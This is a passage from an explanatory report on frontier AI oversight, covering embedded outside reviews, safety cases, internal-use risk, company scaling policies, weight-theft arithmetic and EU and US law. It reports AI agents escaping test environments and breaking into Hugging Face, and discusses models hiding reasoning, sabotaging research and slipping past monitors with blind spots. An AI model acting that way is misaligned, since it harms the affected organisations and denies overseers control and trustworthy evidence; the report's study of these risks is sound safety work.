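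AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test live. It is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and plans to have METR review the incident. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would investigate alongside AISI, and that OpenAI promised to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests.

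### Reviewers inside the company

AISI tested the models on its own computers. It could learn a lot about them this way, but very little about the companies that developed them. In an embedded assessment, independent reviewers usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

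According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Both were small and narrow in scope.

The paper recommends a much larger review, with reviewers working continuously. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned throughout their development. They would see whatever the company's own risk assessors see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request. The reviewers would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar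 body. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

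OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### How outside review goes wrong

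A short review can find problems, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its filters have a weakness of the kind described earlier, which takes 40 hours to find on average. If a tester finds nothing in three days, that chance drops only to 35%. If the tester still finds nothing after three weeks, it drops to about 5%. Even then, the result covers only weaknesses that this tester could have found at that rate, and a more skilled attacker might find others. A company that announces "outside experts tested the model and found no serious problems" tells the public very little unless it also says how long they had.

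Redaction can also prevent readers from checking how reviewers interpreted the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. This matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

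For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories announced for the embedded team in October. Terms can differ between reviews even when the same two organisations are involved, so readers have to check each review separately.

Reviewers may also depend on the company's goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

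The record so far is better than this criticism suggests. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and told readers about the redactions. But those disagreements had few consequences for Anthropic, and nobody yet knows what would happen if reviewers found something that could stop a major release. Gyges is right that an AI company can still send its reviewers away, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that embedded reviews may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

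### The companies' case for limits

Companies have real reasons to restrict outsiders' access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reviewers who work in the company's offices may also come across secrets by accident, such as a training method that takes a minute to explain but may have cost millions of dollars to discover.

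Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information but regarded both incidents as near misses. A developer that gives several organisations a model without safeguards also needs the model to be protected at each of them.

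The usual reply to security concerns about outside review is that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting reviewers, supervising their work, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Working on site also addresses much of the concern, because sensitive material can stay on the company's machines.

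These precautions take time and money, and they will not stop a reviewer from remembering a good idea, so the case for withholding details of a training method is fairly strong. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for giving testers three days instead of three weeks, or for keeping a conclusion from the public when the company could publish it without the technical details.

### Questions to ask about a review

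AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies for independent reviewers, a range of expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Most summaries of outside reviews are too short to show whether a company met these conditions, so a reader may have to put some questions to the company or the reviewers:

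- Did the outsiders attack the safeguards, attack the security around the weights, give specialist advice, or review the whole assessment? Which of these has nobody done?
- Which checkpoints did they see, did those include a version without safeguards, and had internal use already begun?
- How many people worked on it, for how many days, and who chose what they looked at?
- Had they done this kind of work before, in this particular field?
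- What did they ask for and not get, and what reason did the company give?
- Who could remove or change text, and would the redacted material have affected a reader's view of the conclusions?
- Who paid them, and what would they lose if the company disliked the report?
- Where did they disagree with the company, and what did it change as a result?
- Which later changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards would make their conclusions out of date?

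## Deciding on internal use and on release

After the forecasts, tests and outside reviews, someone at the developer has to decide whether staff may use the model, and later whether customers may. No single score measures residual risk, so the developer has to combine its results into an argument that others can check. It also has to decide in advance who can object and who can stop the model once it is in use.

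### From evidence to a decision

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It starts with a claim specific enough to check, unlike "the model is safe." For example, the invented developer, whose figures are illustrative throughout, could claim that it can offer its model to customers for the next three months while keeping the added harm from chemical and biological attacks below its limit of 5 expected deaths a year.

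Three narrower claims support this one, and each needs its own evidence:

- Without safeguards, the model would add at most 20 expected deaths a year. The evidence is the threat model, the experts' estimates and the tests of the unprotected model.
- The safeguards on the service stop at least 95% of that harm. The evidence is the red teams' results, including how long they tried.
- The weights are unlikely enough to leak that the total stays below 5. The evidence is the security tests, including staged thefts.

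The main claim can fail if any of the three fails. The developer should also write down the best case against its own conclusion, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. They also want companies to explain why any standard evidence is missing, because readers otherwise can't tell whether it was left out deliberately or by mistake.

The developer then names the people involved in the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They see internal criticism before they approve a risk report, then send both to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve it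 too.

Staff below the decision-makers can also object. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously flag breaches of the policy, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These protections are useful, but in most cases one of the two people who decide is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

Finally, the developer lists what would reverse the decision. The hypothetical developer might withdraw its model if a tester found a reliable way past the filters, if the security team found signs of an intruder near the weights, or if an update raised the model's score on dangerous tasks by more than expected. Each item on the list needs a named person who can act on it without calling a meeting. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June, eleven days before its agents escaped, and let the test continue.

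### Internal use comes first

The invented developer decides on internal use two months before it decides on release. Far fewer people use the model internally than after release, but they often use a version with fewer safeguards, and the model may have access to the company's code, training systems and weights.

Delaney and colleagues identify two sources of danger, a malicious insider and a model acting on its own. Either could sabotage research, cause a catastrophe directly or copy the model's weights out of the company. A report should examine the means, motive and opportunity of each.

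An insider's means depend on how much the internal model adds to what publicly available models can do, so the developer should compare them on the same dangerous tasks. Evidence about motive includes background checks and past security violations, though even excellent vetting can miss a foreign agent. Evidence about opportunity includes how many people can use the model, retrain it or access its weights, how many have a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and whether the company logs everything they do.

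The number of people with access is one of the easiest things to change. Suppose each of the invented developer's employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of trying to misuse the model. If 400 employees have the version without refusals, the chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is 3.9%. If 60 have it, the chance is 0.6%.

Anthropic's security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders as of February 2026, according to a company risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues. A developer with such a standard can't claim that its security would stop these insiders, so it has to rely on limiting what any one employee can do. Delaney and colleagues propose putting the details in a confidential annex for regulators, because describing the monitoring publicly would help an insider avoid it.

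The model's own means include skill at hacking, recognising tests and hiding its reasoning. To study motive, testers can create a situation in which the model appears to be unwatched and has a chance to misbehave, then see whether it does. They can also look for signs of deception in its internal calculations and collect every odd incident from everyday use, however minor. To judge opportunity, an assessor asks whether the model can run commands, add code to production systems without human review or give itself more access.

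An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm gets weaker with each new model. An argument that it lacks the opportunity holds up best when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model in wide use will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes act as if they share their developer's aims when they don't.

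Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which helps only if the model hasn't learned to leave out its real reasons. Delaney and colleagues report at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally let the content of that reasoning affect the model's rewards. The mistakes affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much they had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

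Sabotage of research may be the hardest harm to notice, because a model can do it by working slightly badly. It could put flawed examples into a successor's training data or make a safety test a little too easy. Developers can test their defences by training a model to commit sabotage and checking whether the monitors catch it.

Suppose the invented developer's monitor flags 60% of such actions, and a successful act of sabotage takes five. If each action has a separate chance of detection, the model escapes notice only 1% of the time:

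0.4⁵ = 0.01

But if the monitor has a blind spot that covers all five actions, it will miss all of them whenever it misses one, and the model could escape detection up to 40% of the time. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the developer has to test the monitor on whole acts of sabotage as well as on single actions. False alarms also matter. If the company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will receive 1,000 false alerts a day and may stop reading them carefully.

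Delaney and colleagues also propose that a company report on any system riskier than those it has released, whether because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. If the system undermines the existing safety case, the company would update the case within 14 days. Otherwise the company would report every three months, so that a series of small changes still gets examined. Fourteen days is reasonable for informing a regulator, but the attack on Hugging Face took less than three days. An update on that schedule would come too late to protect anyone, so the company has to complete its own review before staff get access.

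In their view, the safety case should show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This standard focuses on what the company controls, but if four companies each measure themselves against the other three, the total risk can rise substantially without any of them failing the test.

### The rules at four companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

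Anthropic must also produce an analysis outside this schedule when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Version 3.4 does not require an assessment before a training run starts or for a checkpoint that nobody has put to use. The October 2024 policy came closer to requiring these, since it called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. The hypothetical developer's run would have required an assessment under that policy because of its size alone.

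The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's requirement that safeguards withstand malicious people "either internal or external" as well as misaligned models.

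If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, say publicly what it is doing, and remain more protective than the rival. Those conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements secretly, but being more protective than the rival is a low standard if the rival has almost no protection.

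Google DeepMind, whose framework has reached version 3.1, tests its models for early signs that they are approaching set "critical capability levels". For each level, the framework recommends a degree of security for the model's weights. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews beyond external launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Delaney and colleagues note that this version also describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

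Meta starts its assessment earliest, comparing planned models with existing ones before training, and its conditions apply to development as well as release. Under an earlier Meta framework, from February 2025, only a core research team could have access to a high-risk model. That framework also made risk depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could rate its own model as less risky if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

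Anthropic and OpenAI can loosen their rules in response to competition, and earlier versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's rules allowed the same. When a company says it "will not release" a dangerous model, an assessor should check what conditions are attached.

### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take regardless of what others do and a list of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

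Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case for its own. If even one close competitor is careless, neither promise applies. With several companies close together at the frontier, a pause would probably matter most in that situation.

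Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some future requirements, such as the top level of security on RAND's scale, might be impossible for one company to meet.

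These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument could be right, but it is convenient for any company that wants to keep developing models, and its main premise is hard to test. It assumes that the good a careful company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the danger its own models add and the pressure it puts on rivals to move faster. Ambiguous test results are also at least as good a reason for caution as for flexibility. When Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards.

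Critics disagreed about how bad the change was. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained more broadly that AI companies change their thresholds when a model is about to cross one in a way that seems harmless. A commitment made in advance is meant to bind the company even when it later thinks the case should not count. Anthropic's record gives the complaint some support. The company revised its definition of the automated research threshold twice in the five months after February, and the one for new biological weapons once. It explained each change publicly,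 and the changes may well be improvements, but a company that can redefine a limit at short notice is not tightly bound by it.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. After OpenAI held back its largest planned training run that summer, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable runs or deployments until METR had reviewed Anthropic's own incidents. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they also complained that the company had not provided information they had asked for.

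In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that AI development needs to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). Outsiders could at least try to check the conditions for waiting in the old policy, but it is much harder for them to establish what Anthropic believes.

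### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy on 14 August 2026, describing its models as of 15 July. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of a safety case because it breaks its conclusion into eight claims that readers can dispute separately. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about causes little expected harm, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been detected, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment most likely to exist. The report also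 lists its limitations and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Mowshowitz points out, and Anthropic accepts, that if the first of the eight claims is wrong, many of the others fail too. A model that can hide its actions can also distort the results of the tests and monitoring that supply the rest of the evidence. The eight claims therefore give much less assurance than they would if they were independent.

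Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour as reliably as the report assumes. The company learned of its models' break-ins during cyber tests only when it searched old records. Monitoring was weaker in those tests than in ordinary internal use, so the objection does not refute the report's assumption, but the company had overestimated its oversight in at least one important setting.

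Some of the most useful parts of the report are admissions. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run its models without their bioweapon filters in 133 million exchanges with contractors. An assessment that covers only regular staff and customers would miss this use. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, now considers them valuable because Anthropic revealed problems it could have kept quiet.

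The most disputed part was about automated research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems. The company also thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found that Anthropic had understated how much research was accelerating, and thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. In a separate assessment of the company in October, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating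 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

The factor of two matters because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, or two years of progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so double the rate means growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to growth of about 17 to 729 times a year. The low end is clearly below the threshold and the high end far above it, so the two organisations could reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

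Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any report on that model if redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

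METR had criticised the same part of the previous report, from February. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Outsiders with access to private information therefore found the company's account of automated research too reassuring in two consecutive reports.

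*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter review of the August report and is harder to interpret. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from its evidence but had little means of checking the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

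Such reviews can also come too late to affect the decision they examine, though they can still improve the next one. METR's findings on automated research came out 113 days after the date the report describes, a delay almost as long as the invented developer's whole training run.

### How the frameworks scored

Companies also differ in how much they promise in their frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded each against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, grouped under the same four headings as SaferAI's own framework.

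The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the companies could have improved a good deal without inventing new practices. Almost none of them stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, set a level of ability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

SaferAI chose criteria on which a company that prefers flexible judgement to fixed numbers will score badly. The grades also measure what companies have written, and their conduct may be more or less careful than that. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February, after the comparison, so the scores do not describe its current rules. The comparison is still good evidence that in 2025 most frameworks left out the numbers an outsider would need to tell whether a company had broken its own rules.

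### Theft against release

The hypothetical developer has set a numerical limit, so it can compare the two main ways attackers could get its model. Without safeguards, the model would add 20 expected deaths a year. If the safeguards on its service prevent 95% of this harm, release adds 1.0 expected deaths a year. If thieves post the weights online, the model adds the full 20. The expected harm from a leak is therefore 20 deaths a year multiplied by the chance that a leak has happened. The table uses the chance over two years and assumes that every theft leads to a public leak.

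| Monthly chance of theft | Chance over two years | Expected deaths a year from a leak | Expected deaths a year from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.3% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Theft poses a greater risk than release when the chance of a leak is greater than the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards. Here that share is 5%, so the two risks are equal when the monthly chance of a leak is about 0.21%. A tenfold error in the estimate of 20 deaths would not affect this comparison, because it would change both risks by the same factor. The comparison is therefore more reliable than either figure alone, but such an error could still put the total risk far above the limit.

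Perfect filters would prevent 1.0 expected deaths a year, while cutting the monthly chance of theft from 0.5% to 0.1% would prevent about 1.8. These estimates suggest that a developer that has already worked hard on its filters may gain more from spending on security. But if fewer than about 44% of thefts end in a public leak, release is the larger source of harm in this threat model even when the monthly chance of theft is 0.5%, and the developer may gain more from improving its filters. A secret theft by a state would do a different kind of harm, which needs its own estimate.

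Better safeguards also make theft a larger share of the risk. With filters that stop only 75% of misuse, release would add 5 expected deaths a year, more than twice as many as theft. With filters that stop 99%, release would add 0.2, and even a 0.1% monthly chance of theft would add more than that.

Cancelling the release would remove the 1.0 but leave the 2.3, unless the developer also deleted the weights.

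Release can make theft more likely. In the earlier example where the monthly chance rises to 2% after release, the chance of a leak over two years is about 32%, compared with about 10% if the model is not released and the monthly chance stays at 0.5%. Release then adds about 4.3 expected deaths a year through theft, several times as many as through misuse by customers. The total is 7.0, over the limit of 5, even though the filters work as intended.

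If the new security keeps the monthly chance at 0.1% even after release, the total is only about 1.4. The hypothetical developer's decision therefore depends more on its security tests than on further work on the filters. It could let 60 employees use the model under monitoring from the fifth month, and postpone general release until an outside team has tried to steal the weights from the systems that will serve customers. If that team succeeds, or gets close before anyone notices, the Responsible Scaling Officer or equivalent should have the authority to block the release, and the developer should consider whether it needs to keep the weights.

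## What laws and public commitments require before training and before release

Companies can rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2024, governments have added public commitments and laws, most of which apply shortly before a model's release. No regime in the table requires a developer to get government permission before starting a training run.

| Regime | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | Largest penalty |
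|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Assess risks "as appropriate" | No separate duty | Assess risks | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notify the Commission; run light tests during training | Judge the risks acceptable | Full assessment, with a report to the AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No separate duty | Review the risks before extensive use | Publish a report on the model | $1 million per violation |
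| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No separate duty | Much like California | Much like California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal arrangements (2026) | No known duty | No known duty | Voluntary government access up to 30 days earlier | No fines; the terms are voluntary |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

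The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and protect unreleased weights. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish a framework by February 2025. Details too sensitive to publish would go to trusted bodies, such as the company's home government.

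The Seoul text's promise not to develop a model is worded as strictly as anything in the later laws, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody has the power to check the assessments or impose a fine. Anthropic faced no penalty under the text when it gave up its own commitment to pause.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

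A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter does not require a full assessment before training, but a provider must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must also estimate in its safety framework when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have already reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties. During training, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, defined for instance by time or compute. The invented developer's forecast and its tests at every doubling of compute would probably meet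 these requirements.

Signatories may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If they can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must deal with those risks before going further. This rule covers training and internal use as well as release. Its weakness is that the company sets the criteria and does not have to send its reasons for proceeding to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, until the model goes on the market.

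Before release, the provider must carry out the full assessment, which covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in its risk scenarios would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which would fit into the invented developer's two months.

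Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched properly and could not find anyone qualified.

The AI Office receives an unredacted report by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. A model can therefore reach customers before the AI Office has seen the full assessment, and the provider never has to wait for approval. The chapter requires providers to publish at most summaries, and only in some cases.

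### How the EU code protects weights

The chapter's security rules apply until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it cancels the release. The provider must encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every device and location that holds them, limit who can access them and run background checks on those people. A complete register should have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July.

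The provider also chooses which attackers its security should withstand, taking account of what its models can do, and must explain that choice to the AI Office. The chapter cites RAND's report on securing weights as useful guidance but sets no minimum security level, so two providers with equally dangerous models could prepare for different attackers and both claim to comply.

Models less capable than some open-weight model are exempt from the security rules, which leaves a gap if a provider compares only general ability.

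A provider has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days if the model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to notice can report later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so five days would have given it until 25 July.

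The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand access to a model, fine its provider, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

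### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations happened during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are marketed.

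Other parts of the law support a wider reading. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The European Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model's life.

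The two readings are compatible for a model that eventually goes on sale. Its release brings it under the Act, and the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's research model and a product sold in the EU are one model if both came from the same pretraining run, but it would need a different argument if they did not.

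A European Commission official told Euronews, on condition of anonymity, that the Commission would not enforce the EU AI Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports this statement and the reply of Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one the company has put into service.

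Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better than the official's. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended its test to be sealed. The official's reading also does little to prevent escapes, because the regulator could act only after one had happened.

Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested a more ambitious theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A poor assessment would then be a breach even if nothing escaped. This theory would give the Commission a way to demand precautions before a test, but it also conflicts most directly with the exemption.

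According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

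### How far the EU inquiries have gone

By 21 September the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, covering security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to Euronews. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models.

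On 6 December the Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law, so the dispute over the exemption remains unresolved.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law applies to a company once it starts training such a model, but most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

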